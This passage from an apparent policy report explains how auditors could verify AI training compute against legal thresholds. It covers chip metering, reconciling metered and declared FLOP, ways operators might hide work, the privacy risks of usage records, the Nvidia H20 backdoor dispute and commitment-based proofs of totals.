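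Cloud companies face a similar problem when they divide a data centre's carbon emissions among customers. *Reconciling Bottom-Up Metrics with Top-Down Reporting for Cloud Carbon Accounting* (Wiesner, Lannelongue and colleagues, 2026) proposes estimating each job's emissions from its energy use, subtracting the sum from the provider's reported total, and dividing the remainder among the jobs according to what causes it, such as energy use or the capacity each job needs. The choice of rule can greatly change the result. The paper cites a study whose estimates for busy virtual machines were up to three times those of the French provider OVHcloud, which divides emissions according to the size of the machine a customer rents.

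Wiesner and colleagues point out that any rule that divides the whole remainder among the jobs will make them add up to the reported total. The same is true of compute. If an operator moves operations from a large training run to several small jobs, the jobs will still add up to the total. A matching total therefore doesn't show that the division is right, and an auditor enforcing a threshold should assign any unexplained operations to the largest run.

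Each generation of chip needs a separate conversion. If 2,000 of the 10,000 chips were a newer model with twice the peak rate, the run would total 1.24 × 10^25 operations at the same utilization. An auditor who treated every chip as the older model would miss a sixth of those operations. If the records do not show which chips a job used, the auditor can calculate an upper limit by assuming the job used the fastest ones.

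Mixed hardware can also let an operator cheat when the auditor relies on outside measurements. Baker and colleagues give an example with two servers and two types of work, A and B. The readings show that the first server could have done either 100 operations of A or 200 of B, and the second either 200 of A or 100 of B. The operator declares 100 of A on the first server and 100 of B on the second. It actually did 200 of B on the first and 200 of A on the second, which is enough to produce the declared results and hide another 200 operations. A rule against such an inefficient division of work could prevent this, since an honest operator would normally give each server the work it does best.

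### Runs that stop, restart or move

Wan and colleagues describe a run on 1,000 GPUs that started 28 times in ten days because of failures and software changes. The auditor can get an upper limit on the total by treating all 28 parts as one run, unless the operator shows that they trained different models. Work repeated after a restart still counts as hardware operations.

Measurements from one part of a run may not apply to the rest. In ByteDance's three-month run, engineers kept improving the software, and utilization rose by a quarter. If utilization had risen steadily from 40% to 50%, an auditor who applied the starting figure to the whole run would have understated the total by about 11%.

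In the largest runs, some chips may stop while others keep running. At 100,000 GPUs, Salpekar and colleagues expect a failure every 18 minutes, and restarting the whole job takes up to ten minutes. Their system restarts only the affected group, usually thousands of GPUs, while the others continue. Multiplying the number of chips by the length of the run would count the idle time of the stopped chips as use. Adding up each chip's own total avoids this mistake.

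The groups in that system can be in different buildings, so one building's records may cover only part of a run. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that several sites with about 5,000 chips each could carry out a large run together, which makes it risky to exempt small sites from monitoring.

Suppose the invented run spent its first 20 days with a provider that kept full logs, then moved to 10,000 identical chips at another provider that kept only bills. The first part used 6.9 × 10^24 operations. The second could add up to 8.6 × 10^24 if the chips ran at their peak rate, so the upper limit for the whole run is about 1.56 × 10^25. An auditor who did not know about the second provider could not calculate an upper limit for the run.

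### Counts that travel with the data

The procedure so far depends on someone correctly assigning each entry to a job. Petrie and Aarne describe a way to avoid this by sending the count from chip to chip along with the data. Their design relies on the FlexHEG guarantee processor beside each chip and works in four steps:

1. Each chip turns off and on again to erase any stored data.
2. Its guarantee processor creates a new session number and sets the count for that session to zero.
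3. Whenever the chip sends data, the guarantee processor first sends its whole log, which lists every session that could have influenced the data and the number of operations each had done.
4. The receiving processor adds any new sessions to its own log. If a session is already there, it keeps the higher of the two counts.

Separate counts are necessary because chips often send results back and forth. In the example that Petrie and Aarne give, one chip does 2,000 operations and sends the result to another, which does 1,000 more and sends its result back:

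| Event | Log of chip A | Log of chip B |
|---|---|---|
| A does 2,000 operations | A: 2,000 | B: 0 |
| A sends its result to B | A: 2,000 | A: 2,000, B: 0 |
| B does 1,000 operations | A: 2,000 | A: 2,000, B: 1,000 |
| B sends its result to A | A: 2,000, B: 1,000 | A: 2,000, B: 1,000 |

Both logs now add up to the correct total of 3,000. If each chip kept only one running total, B would report 3,000 and A would add its own 2,000 again, making 5,000.

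A chip could also do extra work after sending its log but before it finished sending the data. To cover this, the log includes an allowance for operations during the transfer, and the guarantee processor stops the transfer if the chip exceeds it. The allowance adds only a fixed error, because the receiving chip keeps the highest count instead of adding successive counts.

A log covering a million sources would be about 30 MB, which Petrie and Aarne consider small compared with the gigabytes that chips normally exchange. It would be a heavier burden on chips that exchange small partial results many times per step. Intermediate devices could send one count for a whole group, but if two groups overlapped, the receiver would have no way to identify which work had been counted twice.

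Data from outside the cluster is harder to handle because an operator could disguise the results of an earlier run as ordinary training data. The log would record the amount of outside data and its hash, and an auditor would have to confirm where the data came from. Alternatively, the system could accept only data that had existed for several months. Petrie and Aarne estimate that with a limit of 10^26 operations per run and a three-month delay, reaching 10^27 by chaining runs would take at least 30 months.

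Data leaving the cluster could carry a signed certificate with the full log. A saved model could then keep its compute count even if it moved to another site or restarted on different chips.

Central summation, in which one computer adds up the totals of all the chips in a job, is much easier than the travelling count. It could use the counters in existing chips, and it includes work whose results never left the chip, which the travelling count would miss. But a central total is reliable only if the list of jobs is accurate. If a developer reported the invented run as two unrelated jobs of equal size, central summation would give 5.2 × 10^24 for each, and both would appear to be below the threshold. The travelling count would follow the model from one job to the other.

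The travelling count can also be too high, because it includes everything a chip did since it last restarted. If the chips did not restart between the small experiments and the training run, the count could rise to 1.11 × 10^25. The travelling count would also need a guarantee processor on every chip, and the counts would carry any calibration error with them.

### What a dishonest collector could change

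In a large cluster, readings might pass through several collectors. A program on each server could add up the totals of its eight chips, another could add up the servers in a rack, and a third could add up the racks. If the collectors forward only their sums, a dishonest one could leave out a chip or lower a reading, and the final figure wouldn't show it. The collector for a rack of 80 chips could hide at most 0.8% of the invented run, while the collector for the whole site could hide any amount.

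*Secure Hierarchical In-Network Aggregation in Sensor Networks* describes a way to total sensor readings when attackers may control some of the devices. Each collector must commit to its sums, and every sensor then checks that they include its own reading correctly. The attacker can still report false readings from sensors it controls, but gains nothing more by falsifying the sums. In a chip cluster, the operator might block a chip's complaint, so the verifier would need a signed confirmation from every chip and would treat a missing one as an objection.

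Collectors have little need to add up simple running totals along the way, because signed totals are small enough to forward individually. A collector can then withhold a total but cannot change it, and if a total is missing, the auditor can assume that chip ran at its peak rate. Sending only sums makes more sense if the operator wants to keep individual chips' readings private, and the chips could also encrypt their readings before anyone adds them.

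A collector might still attach the wrong job name to a correct total, because the chip's signature covers the operations but not the scheduler's label. The auditor can compare the labels with network records of which chips worked together. If those records are missing, the only safe upper limit for any one run is the total for the whole cluster.

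## When should the metered total match what the developer declares?

Even when the developer is honest and the meter is accurate, the metered total will usually be higher than the declared one. Developers normally declare model operations, while a meter counts hardware operations. The two would match only if the chips never repeated a calculation and did nothing except train the model. Suppose a developer declares a run of 10^25 FLOP, but the chips executed 1.5 × 10^25, partly because they recalculated some results instead of storing them. An auditor needs to know how much of the gap is ordinary and which parts the law counts.

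### Where the extra operations come from

The largest ordinary cause of a mismatch is recalculating intermediate results to save memory. Without recalculation, training takes six operations per parameter for each token, two in the forward pass, which makes the predictions, and four in the backward pass, which works out the corrections. The backward pass needs the forward pass's intermediate results, called activations. Storing them takes a lot of memory, so developers often discard them and recalculate them when needed. If the chips repeat the whole forward pass, they execute eight operations per parameter instead of six, or a third more. Recalculating only some of the activations adds less.

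Failures also make chips repeat work. *Apertus* (2025), the technical report on a family of open Swiss language models, describes a run that saved its state every 250 steps and failed every few hours. At full scale, 250 steps took about 24 minutes, so a failure would lose an average of 12 minutes of work. With one failure every four hours, the chips would repeat about 5% of the training.

Padding adds a similar amount. Pedersen and colleagues measured it at one to two percentage points, which is 2.5% to 5% of the operations in a job running at 40%. Calculations based on a model's design, such as those in *What Does a Token Cost?* (2026), leave padding out. Developers also test a model during training. Testing on 1% as many tokens as the model trains on adds about 0.3%, because a test needs only the forward pass.

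For a run of 10^25 model operations, the high end of each estimate gives:

| Cause | Increase | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Model operations | | 1.00 × 10^25 |
| Recomputing all activations | 33% | 1.33 × 10^25 |
| Repeating steps after failures | 5% | 1.40 × 10^25 |
| Padding | 5% | 1.47 × 10^25 |
| Testing during the run | 0.3% | 1.47 × 10^25 |

Together, these causes account for almost all of the gap of 1.5 × 10^25 operations in the example. Recomputing every activation once would account for only two-thirds of it, so the developer should be able to name other causes.

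The declared figure also depends on the formula used to calculate it. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) finds that the standard formulas differ mainly in how they count attention, the part of a language model that compares tokens with one another. Some formulas include comparisons with later tokens, although the model doesn't use the results. In *Compute-Constrained Data Selection* (2024), a detailed count for Meta's Llama 2 70B was 20% higher than the estimate from the simple rule of six operations per parameter per token.

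A different definition of an operation can double the total. *Apertus LLM Family Expansion via Distillation and Quantization* (2026) lists the small model Qwen3-0.6B, trained on 36 trillion tokens, at 6.5 × 10^22 FLOP. The simple rule gives 1.3 × 10^23. The paper apparently counts a multiplication and the following addition as one operation instead of two. The European threshold for a general-purpose model, 10^23 FLOP, lies between the two figures.

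If an auditor mistakes 8-bit work for 16-bit work, the metered total will be half what it should be, which is an error of the same size in the other direction.

### What the law counts

The European Commission (2025) tells providers to count, as a general rule, all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. Its guidelines for the 10^25 threshold give these examples:

| Providers should count | Providers need not count |
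|---|---|
| All compute that directly contributes to updating the model's parameters, including later fine-tuning | Recomputing activations to save memory |
| Generating private synthetic data (training examples written by a model), including discarded examples | Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible |
| Training other models whose weights the developer merges into this one or uses as its starting point | Training a "parent" model whose outputs teach this one, or an auxiliary model that scores its answers |
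| | Evaluations, safety testing and exploratory research |

A developer that generates 100 examples and trains on the best ten has to count the work of generating all 100. But it doesn't have to count the work of a whole data-generation experiment that fails and whose results it discards.

Under these rules, a developer who executed 1.5 × 10^25 operations could correctly declare about 10^25. The guidelines do not mention padding or steps repeated after a failure. They require providers to count all operations equally, whatever the number format.

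The guidelines also let providers estimate compute by multiplying the number of chips, time, peak rate and "GPU utilisation", but do not specify which kind of utilization. Readings from the matrix counters would include recomputation, which the guidelines exclude. The busy-time percentage from nvidia-smi would be much less accurate. A regulator should specify utilization based on model operations.

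The permitted error of 30% applies to the reported estimate. A provider could therefore report 8 × 10^24 FLOP and stay within the margin even if the true figure were 1.04 × 10^25, which is above the threshold. Providers have to document their assumptions, so an auditor can at least check whether they all shift the estimate in the same direction.

Under California's SB 53, a model's training compute includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. The definition does not mention recomputation, synthetic data or a margin of error. If a model needs 8 × 10^25 operations and recomputation raises the hardware total to 1.07 × 10^26, the definition does not settle whether the model has crossed the 10^26 threshold. The same question could arise under New York's RAISE Act.

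### When training looks like inference

Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on answers it generates, makes the metered and declared totals harder to compare. Generating the answers is inference, but its purpose is to train the model.

*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts two operations per parameter for each token when generating an answer and six when updating the model. Many methods also run the answer through a reference copy of the model, to keep the new version from changing too much, which takes another two. With the reference copy, 40% of the arithmetic looks like inference, compared with 25% without it.

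Generation takes a larger share of the compute if the developer discards many answers. *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) counts generated tokens separately from the tokens used for updates. If a model generates ten answers of equal length for each one it learns from, generation takes 20 operations per parameter for every six that updates take, or 77% of the total.

Generating answers can take most of the time in a reinforcement learning training step, according to the survey *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026). Newer systems often generate answers on one set of chips while another set updates the model, as *ReFlow* (2026) describes. A current probe on a generating chip could correctly classify all of its work as inference. An auditor who subtracted all inference from the metered total would then miss those chips' contribution to training.

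Developers can make the same mistake by relying on their software. *Planner-R1* (2025) notes that VERL, a common tool for reinforcement learning, reports utilization only for the updates. A developer who calculated compute from that figure would leave out the generation and the reference copy, which make up 40% of the total in the first example above.

The Commission's rules count the compute used to generate answers, including discarded ones, but not the compute used to train a model that scores them. They do not specify whether running the scoring model or the reference copy counts. The developer should list each of these separately, with the number of tokens generated and the number used for updates. Network records can help check the list, because answers for customers leave the data centre, while answers for training go to the chips that update the model, and those chips send new weights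 back.

### A worked example: Apertus 70B

*Apertus* gives unusually full figures for its largest model:

| Quantity | Published figure |
|---|---|
| Parameters | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 15 trillion |
| Training compute | 6.74 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Chip time for the main run | About 6 million GPU-hours |
| Speed on 4,096 chips | 723 tokens per second per chip |
| Time to train the model once the system was working well | About 90 days on 4,096 chips |
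| Energy for those 90 days | 5 GWh |

The simple rule gives 6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12), or 6.3 × 10^24 operations, 7% less than the published figure. The chips were Nvidia GH200s, which have a peak 16-bit rate of 989 trillion operations per second. In 6 million hours, they could have done:

(6 × 10^6) × 3,600 × (989 × 10^12) ≈ 2.14 × 10^25 operations

The declared work therefore implies a utilization of about 32%. The published speed implies 33%, so the figures are consistent. But an auditor who had only the GPU-hours and the declaration could not explain a gap of 1.46 × 10^25 operations, which is more than twice the declared run and well above the European threshold.

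The 5 GWh energy figure is the 90-day estimate of 8.8 million GPU-hours multiplied by an assumed 560 watts, so it cannot serve as an independent check. That estimate includes failures, downtime and other overheads, which the 6 million GPU-hours leave out. Because of this difference, dividing 5 GWh by 6 million GPU-hours gives 833 watts per chip module. This is above the operators' 660-watt limit and might lead an auditor to suspect a false record.

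### How much utilization should an auditor expect?

The chips could not really have run at their peak rate throughout. Baker and colleagues suggest working out how many chip-hours the declared work would need if the operator were highly efficient:

explained chip-hours = declared model operations ÷ (peak operations per hour × best realistic utilization)

Reports on other models suggest what is realistic. *Neurograf v1* (2026) reports only 12% for a 160-million-parameter model on four H100s. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives 21% for steady training, or 18% including the slow periods after restarts. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) reports 20% to 33% for the 70-billion-parameter version of the next Apertus release, but the model's effective training speed was about 30% lower after allowing for startup, saving and stalls. *Arkios* (2026) reached 43% on a single server with eight H100s.

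If 43% is the best realistic rate, the declared work accounts for 4.4 million of Apertus 70B's 6 million GPU-hours. At the same rate, the other 1.6 million hours could have supplied 2.4 × 10^24 operations. If the auditor can confirm that the training software really ran at 33%, the declared work accounts for 5.7 million hours, and the remainder falls to about 3 × 10^23 operations, much of which could be due to rounding the total to 6 million. Hidden work in 8-bit numbers could roughly double the number of operations in either remainder.

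Using the higher rate protects the auditor against an operator who hides a faster program, but it makes an honest, inefficient operator look suspicious. Baker and colleagues suggest the verifier could help such operators run their work more efficiently. Rival states might object to giving each other this help.

### Re-running part of the work

A better way to find the true rate is to repeat parts of the run on a trusted cluster. This resembles the retraining step in Shavit's design, but the verifier also measures how long each step takes and how many operations the chips execute.

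With batches of 16.8 million tokens, the size used in Apertus's tests on 4,096 chips, 15 trillion tokens would take about 893,000 steps. Re-running four stretches of 250 steps would repeat about 0.1% of the training. If the counters showed an average of 10^19 hardware operations per step, the whole run would total 8.9 × 10^24 operations, about a third more than the declared figure, as expected with full recomputation.

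A verifier can accurately resume training from a saved copy only if the developer has kept the optimizer state, running statistics that help determine the next update, along with the weights. According to *Apertus 1.5*, a full copy of its 70-billion-parameter model takes up about 1.2 terabytes, but only 132 gigabytes without the optimizer state, so the developers kept full copies only from the end of each training phase. An audit rule would have to require some full copies from within each phase as well.

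Short stretches of training are easier to check. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) found that the numerical differences between original and repeated training were small but grew with the length of the stretch. Random checks can still miss a record that joins pieces of two different runs, because the only inconsistency is at the join. Baker and colleagues recommend a low-compute test of every stretch, such as looking for sudden jumps in the weights.

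Re-running confirms the declared work and how much compute it used, but it does not show what else the chips did. The auditor still has to subtract that amount from the metered total and ask what the remaining compute was used for.

### Asking for an itemized account

The developer could explain the rest in a table like the one for the 10^25 run, with evidence for each line. The training code and a re-run would show how much recomputation to expect. Scheduler records and saved copies of the model would show how many steps the developer repeated, and profiling a few steps would measure the padding.

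The account also has to cover work outside the final run. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) gives GPU-hours for the stages that led to the released model, but leaves out tests, discarded runs and retries. *Apertus 1.5* logged about 2 million GPU-hours of production training, while the project's allocation was 9 million. The logged figure excludes some phases of the main training, later training, evaluation and experiments. These omissions are not suspicious, but an auditor who compared the whole allocation with the declared training would find most of the allocation unexplained.

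### Hiding work in an inflated declaration

A small gap between the metered and declared totals can also be misleading, because an operator can overstate the work done on its declared jobs and use the difference to hide another job.

The simplest way to hide computation is to exaggerate recomputation. Suppose a developer declares 10^25 model operations and says that it recomputed every activation. The meter shows 1.33 × 10^25, which matches that claim. If the developer actually stored all the activations, 3.3 × 10^24 operations went to something else. Re-running the submitted code would not reveal this if the developer had used different code in the real run. The auditor could compare the memory that the real run used with the memory the submitted code needs, because storing activations takes more memory than recomputing them.

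Baker and colleagues describe three other methods:

- The operator claims to have run the same job, or nearly the same one, more often than it did. An auditor can look for near-duplicates and ask why they were necessary.
- The submitted code contains calculations that contribute nothing, which the operator never ran. Baker and colleagues consider this the hardest to detect. They suggest inspecting the code and checking whether the model is as good as its declared compute would predict.
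- The operator declares inference by a large model but predicts the answers more cheaply. The auditor can ask for the large model's activations too, and check that a re-run reproduces them.

A developer could also hide compute in reinforcement learning by claiming to have generated and discarded a huge number of answers. The rules could require it to keep the discarded answers so that an auditor can regenerate a random sample. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) estimates that checking samples from a large inference service would take between 0.001% and 0.16% of the service's compute.

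### A rule for reading gaps

The Commission's 30% margin would be a poor test for metered totals, because recomputing every activation adds 33%. A regulator who applied the margin directly would flag every developer who did so. For ordinary training, the auditor could start with these ranges instead:

| Metered total compared with declared model operations | How to read it |
|---|---|
| Lower | Check the formula and number format first, then look for missing records or an inflated declaration |
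| Up to 10% higher | Ordinary, even without recomputation |
| 10% to 50% higher | Ordinary if the developer can show enough recomputation |
| More than 50% higher | Ask for an itemized account |
| About twice as high | Check whether the developer counted a multiplication and an addition as one operation |

For reinforcement learning, the auditor should add generation and any reference copy to the declared total before using the table.

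The auditor then needs a tolerance for whatever the developer's account leaves unexplained. Suppose regulators audit 200 honest runs a year, and the remaining errors follow a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 10%. For a run of 10^25 operations, the choice looks like this:

| Tolerance | Honest runs flagged each year | Operations that could go unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 32 | 10^24 |
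| 20% | 5 | 2 × 10^24 |
| 30% | Fewer than 1 | 3 × 10^24 |

The disagreements in Pedersen and colleagues' data suggest that real errors may be more widely spread. A tolerance of 20% would be a reasonable start if exceeding it led only to a request for records and a re-run. An accusation should require evidence that contradicts the developer's explanation.

A percentage tolerance allows too many unexplained operations in the largest runs. For a run of 10^26 operations, 20% is 2 × 10^25, enough to hide the training of a second model at twice the European threshold of 10^25. The rule therefore also needs a fixed limit on unexplained operations, well below the threshold the rule is meant to enforce.

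## What do usage records reveal about customers?

The records that best explain a gap between the metered and declared totals also reveal the most about the company that made them. A yearly total reveals little, but per-second readings can help identify a model's design, and a copy of a chip's memory can contain the model itself and its users' conversations.

| Record | What an informed reader could learn |
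|---|---|
| Yearly total of operations | Roughly how many chips the company runs |
| Hourly utilization | When a training run began and ended, when a product launched, how much capacity is spare |
| Per-second power | The model's family, and perhaps its number of layers |
| Counters for each program | The type, order and size of the layers |
| Communication map | How the developer divides the model among chips, its approximate size, signs of reinforcement learning |
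| Memory snapshot | The weights, and any training data or users' text in memory at the time |

### Totals and hourly figures

Suppose a company reports 1.26 × 10^26 operations for a year. A chip with a peak rate of 10^15 FLOP/s can do at most 3.15 × 10^22 in that time, so the company must have at least 4,000 of them. If the chips ran at 20% to 60% of their peak rate, it would have between 6,700 and 20,000. A rival could probably learn as much from news of the company's purchases.

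Hourly utilization would be more useful to a rival. If 8,000 chips worked steadily for 35 days and then went idle, the company had probably just finished a training run of about 10^25 operations. If activity later picked up and followed customers' waking hours, that would suggest a product launch. If many chips were idle every night, customers would know that the company had spare capacity to sell, and they could bargain for a lower price.

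### Power readings

In *Energon*, Chaudhuri, Shukla and colleagues (2025) showed that even slow power readings can reveal a model's family and structure. They recorded the power and temperature of an Nvidia A40, a data-centre GPU, about seven times a second for two minutes while it ran a model. They made 100 recordings of each model, trained a classifier on 80 and tested it on the other 20. The classifier identified the model's family for 95% of the language-model recordings and 91% of the vision-model recordings. It also identified the number of layers and attention heads (parallel parts of a layer that compare tokens) with 100% accuracy.

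The classifier chose among designs it had already seen, and the language models had at most 3 billion parameters, so the experiment doesn't show that power readings would expose a new design running on thousands of chips. But it weakens Rahman and Tajdari's claim that their nine readings are "privacy-preserving". The nine include power, temperature, and traffic to and from the host computer. An attack called Veiled Pathways used that kind of traffic to identify the language model another customer was running on a shared GPU.

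Fu, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe that attack in *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* and add one that targets users. They ran a language model in one partition of an A100 and read the whole chip's power use from an ordinary account. The model kept a compressed summary of earlier text, which affected how it processed later text. After the model had read a person's private text, they could infer that person's age from the power it used on later, public requests. The attacker had to know the model, repeat the requests and calibrate the method during the same session, and the private texts were artificial. An auditor reading old power logs would not normally have that much control.

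Faster measurements reveal more. Maia, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?*, held a $3 magnetic sensor within millimetres of a GPU's power cable and took 47,000 samples a second. They trained software on the signals of 500 networks to recognize each operation. It recovered the exact sequence of operations for 40 of 64 other networks. The researchers also rebuilt seven well-known image-recognition networks from their signals. Trained on the same data as the originals, the copies performed almost as well.

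By 2026, an attacker could estimate a neural network's structure from a GPU's radio emissions, without access to the cable. In *Peering Inside the Black-Box*, Xiao, Feng and colleagues recorded emissions from five consumer GPUs during 141,000 neural network runs. Their system worked from up to 6 metres away, even through walls. It was 97.6% accurate at dividing the signal into layers and 94.0% accurate at estimating the layers' settings. It did not try to recover the weights, but *Kraken* (2026) found that emissions from a GPU running a small Llama model varied with the weights. That test used 300,000 recordings and showed only that some information leaked.

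These experiments are relevant to the probes that a verifier might install to measure electrical current. Even the most heavily downsampled recordings that Gargiulo and Kulp tested kept about 39,000 samples per second, which is close to the rate of Maia and colleagues' sensor, so they might still reveal a model's layers.

### Programs, networks and memory

Researchers have inferred details of neural networks from GPU counters. In *Rendered Insecure* (2018), Naghibijouybari, Neupane and colleagues ran a spy program on the same GPU as a small neural network. The two programs competed for memory and processors, which changed the spy program's counter readings. The spy program used these readings to identify the size of the network's input layer, which ranged from 64 to 65,536 neurons, with 88.6% precision. Nvidia responded with a security bulletin and a driver patch, according to UC Riverside's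 *Discovering new type of vulnerabilities affecting Graphical Processing Units* (2020).

In *Neural Network Model Extraction Attacks in Edge Devices by Hearing Architectural Hints*, Hu, Liang and colleagues (2019) studied what someone could learn by monitoring the connections between a GPU, its memory and the host computer. They simulated this monitoring with an Nvidia profiling tool, recording how long each kernel ran and how much data it read and wrote. From these records, their software recovered the order of layers with an error of 2% to 7% for two common families of image networks, and 12% to 13% for more complex designs. Encrypting the data would not have prevented this, because the method did not use the data's contents.

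A log of every program, which some metering proposals include, would give an auditor similar timings and sizes without tapping the hardware. A leak could also make the model easier to attack. Hu and colleagues altered images to make a network misclassify them in a chosen way. This worked 75.9% of the time when they developed the alterations on copies of the recovered design, but at most 25.5% when they used unrelated designs.

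Communication maps show how a training run is organized. Jiang and colleagues note that customers of training platforms conceal how many machines a job uses and how those machines divide the work. The method reconstructed the timing of training steps to within 0.3% from network records alone. Someone with these records could also estimate the model's size from the volume of gradients each replica sends per step. Regular transfers of new weights to a separate group of chips would suggest reinforcement learning.

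A very detailed map of traffic between chips might expose what users write. In mixture-of-experts models, the text determines which experts handle each token. Fu and colleagues cite an attack, MoEcho, that reconstructed a model's answers from the sequence of experts it used. Recording only the total traffic between each pair of chips each minute would hide that sequence but still show which chips worked together.

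Memory snapshots are the most intrusive record. Inspectors who check the hashes in Shavit's design need to see the weights and training data. Snapshots of chips that serve users could also expose private conversations. Fu and colleagues found that they could predict private facts and hidden instructions from a small, noisy sample of a model's stored summary, even after the conversation had moved on to public subjects.

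### Who would learn something new?

A cloud provider already has its customers' rental records and can measure their network traffic and power use. It would learn little more from a meter unless the meter listed programs or copied memory. But Google and Amazon train their own models and also rent chips to other developers, so a customer may have reason to hide even its chip utilization from its provider.

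A regulator starts with much less information, and the records it collected would attract thieves. O'Gara and colleagues also warn that a government could use such records to extend surveillance or restrict legitimate work. They add that authoritarian governments already have many other tools for digital surveillance, so it is unclear how much difference chip records would make.

Chip vendors know what they sold but not how customers use it. Usage records could help vendors enforce their terms of service, for example against customers who build AI clusters from cheaper gaming chips. A vendor could also see which customers were short of capacity and charge them more.

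If usage records leaked, developers could learn what had worked for a competitor. O'Gara and colleagues fear that this would speed up the race between developers, and that even the fear of leaks could make them hurry. A foreign state might be more interested in military work, where a sudden rise in activity could be revealing by itself. Exempting military chips would protect this information, but it would also let someone hide a training run on them.

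### The dispute over Nvidia's H20

The argument about who can trust a vendor's hardware became public in 2025. Nvidia had designed the H20 chip for China to comply with American export limits. In July, the US government said it would allow sales to resume after a three-month halt. On 31 July, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain possible "backdoors", hidden functions that would let an outsider spy on or control a chip. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls to put tracking functions in exported chips, and American AI experts' statements that Nvidia already had the technology to locate chips and shut them down remotely. The regulator's notice included no technical evidence that the H20 contained a backdoor.

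On 5 August Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, denied that the company's chips had backdoors, kill switches or spyware, and wrote that building them in would give hackers a permanent weakness to exploit. He contrasted such functions with optional software that the customer controls. He also cited the Clipper chip, a 1990s device that gave US agencies a way to listen to encrypted calls. It was never widely adopted because of concerns about privacy and security flaws. O'Gara and colleagues use the same example as a warning to people who design metering hardware.

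China's concern was reasonable even without evidence against this particular chip. A buyer cannot easily search a modern processor for hidden circuits, and there were real American proposals for mandatory tracking. Nvidia could not prove that the chip had no hidden circuits, and a tracking requirement would have made its chips harder to sell.

Chinese authorities discouraged companies from buying the H20 that August. In September they told large technology companies to stop buying the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia chip made for China. Nvidia's position has become harder to defend since it decided to require specialist AI cloud companies abroad to run Fleet Intelligence. The software sends readings to an American company, and customers who have to run it no longer have the choice that Reber emphasized.

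A treaty between the United States and China could not rely on records that only one side's vendor controls. O'Gara and colleagues suggest publishing the design of the monitoring mechanism and having chips reject any update that several countries have not approved. Publishing the design would not prove that a factory had followed it, so both sides would still need to inspect samples.

### Protecting records without advanced cryptography

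Reporting usage less often is the simplest protection, but rounding the figures may work better. Naghibijouybari and colleagues tested both against a spy program that used changes in the GPU's free memory to identify which of 50 websites a user was visiting. Reducing the program's maximum rate from about 16,000 memory checks a second to a few still left its precision at about 40%. Rounding the memory figure to the nearest 8 MB or so cut precision to about 7%. They did not test these defences on neural networks.

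A compute meter can round its running total with little loss of accuracy. Suppose 10,000 chips together do 4 × 10^18 operations a second, and the operator reports their total to the nearest 10^23. The published figure changes only about every seven hours, which hides short experiments and brief peaks in demand. The rounding error never exceeds 5 × 10^22 operations, or 0.5% of the European threshold.

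Coarse records make it harder to find undeclared training. Hourly power averages would remove the rhythm that the building-level detector relies on. A verifier that received only total energy would have only the very loose limit on hidden work that Kimpson and colleagues calculated. A yearly total of operations would be accurate, but the verifier could use it to clear only small operators, because a company with 10,000 busy chips exceeds the European threshold many times over each year, whether or not any single run does.

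A sensor could avoid some of this loss by classifying the current on the spot and releasing only a label, such as "training" or "inference". The verifier then could not re-examine the signal with a better classifier unless the site kept the original recording.

**Delayed release**, one of Petrie and Aarne's suggestions, would protect launch dates as well as new methods. With a six-month delay, the verifier would receive the first records of a 35-day run almost five months after the run ended. The operator could instead send rounded totals immediately and detailed records later. The verifier would then learn promptly that the chips had done enough work to cross a threshold, but would have to wait for the detailed records to learn whether all that work went into one model.

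**Storing records locally and opening them only after an incident** protects customers better, because most records would never leave the building. This works for investigating accidents, but someone could secretly train a model without causing a visible incident, so nobody would have a reason to open the log. Letting inspectors also open a small random sample would restore much of the chance of detection, but it would expose some innocent customers' work.

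Access limits need not hinder the verifier if they exclude only people who have no part in the audit. After Chaudhuri and colleagues reported their findings, Nvidia said that operators should disable telemetry for sensitive uses, including partitioned GPUs and confidential computing. Disabling it entirely would also cut off the data to any monitor that relied on it. A better arrangement would block other customers but keep a protected path to the meter.

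Stricter limits weaken detection. If each auditor could see only one provider's records, nobody could total the compute used by a run split among several providers. O'Gara and colleagues would monitor only the highest-risk hardware and exempt gaming chips, which would leave any training on those chips unrecorded. They also prefer to share data only with the operator's knowledge and consent. An operator with something to hide would refuse, so the rules would have to penalize refusal, for example by counting the chips as if they had run at their peak rate.

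**Legal confidentiality** lets the auditor see everything but forbids disclosure to anyone else. O'Gara and colleagues propose written limits on who may read the records and for what purpose, with court review and protection for whistleblowers. Outside researchers, however, can no longer check the auditor's conclusions. The protection also depends on a court that can punish a breach. That may satisfy a company dealing with its own regulator, but a state handing records to a rival state would have no such court.

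## Can a total be proved without showing the records?

A state that has no court to protect its secrets may refuse to hand over its usage records, but checking a compute threshold may not require them. The verifier only has to know that the chips' counts add up to a stated total, or to less than the limit. An operator can prove either with little computation while keeping each count secret. Proving that the training happened as declared is much harder, and in 2026 it still takes too much computation to do for a whole frontier run.

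### Adding up hidden counts

A commitment is a short value that fixes a number without revealing it. A hash of the count and a random number would do that, but nobody can add up hashes. Pedersen commitments can be added. To make one, a chip chooses a secret random number and calculates:

commitment = g^count × h^random

Here g and h are public numbers, and the chip keeps only the remainder after dividing by a fixed prime. Multiplying two commitments adds their exponents, so the product is a commitment to the sum of the two counts.

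Suppose three chips did 3, 2 and 4 units of work, and the limit is 10 units. With g = 2, h = 3 and the prime 23, the calculation looks like this:

| | Count | Random number | Calculation | Commitment (remainder) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip A | 3 | 4 | 2^3 × 3^4 = 648 | 4 |
| Chip B | 2 | 1 | 2^2 × 3^1 = 12 | 12 |
| Chip C | 4 | 3 | 2^4 × 3^3 = 432 | 18 |
| All three | 9 | 8 | 4 × 12 × 18 = 864 | 13 |

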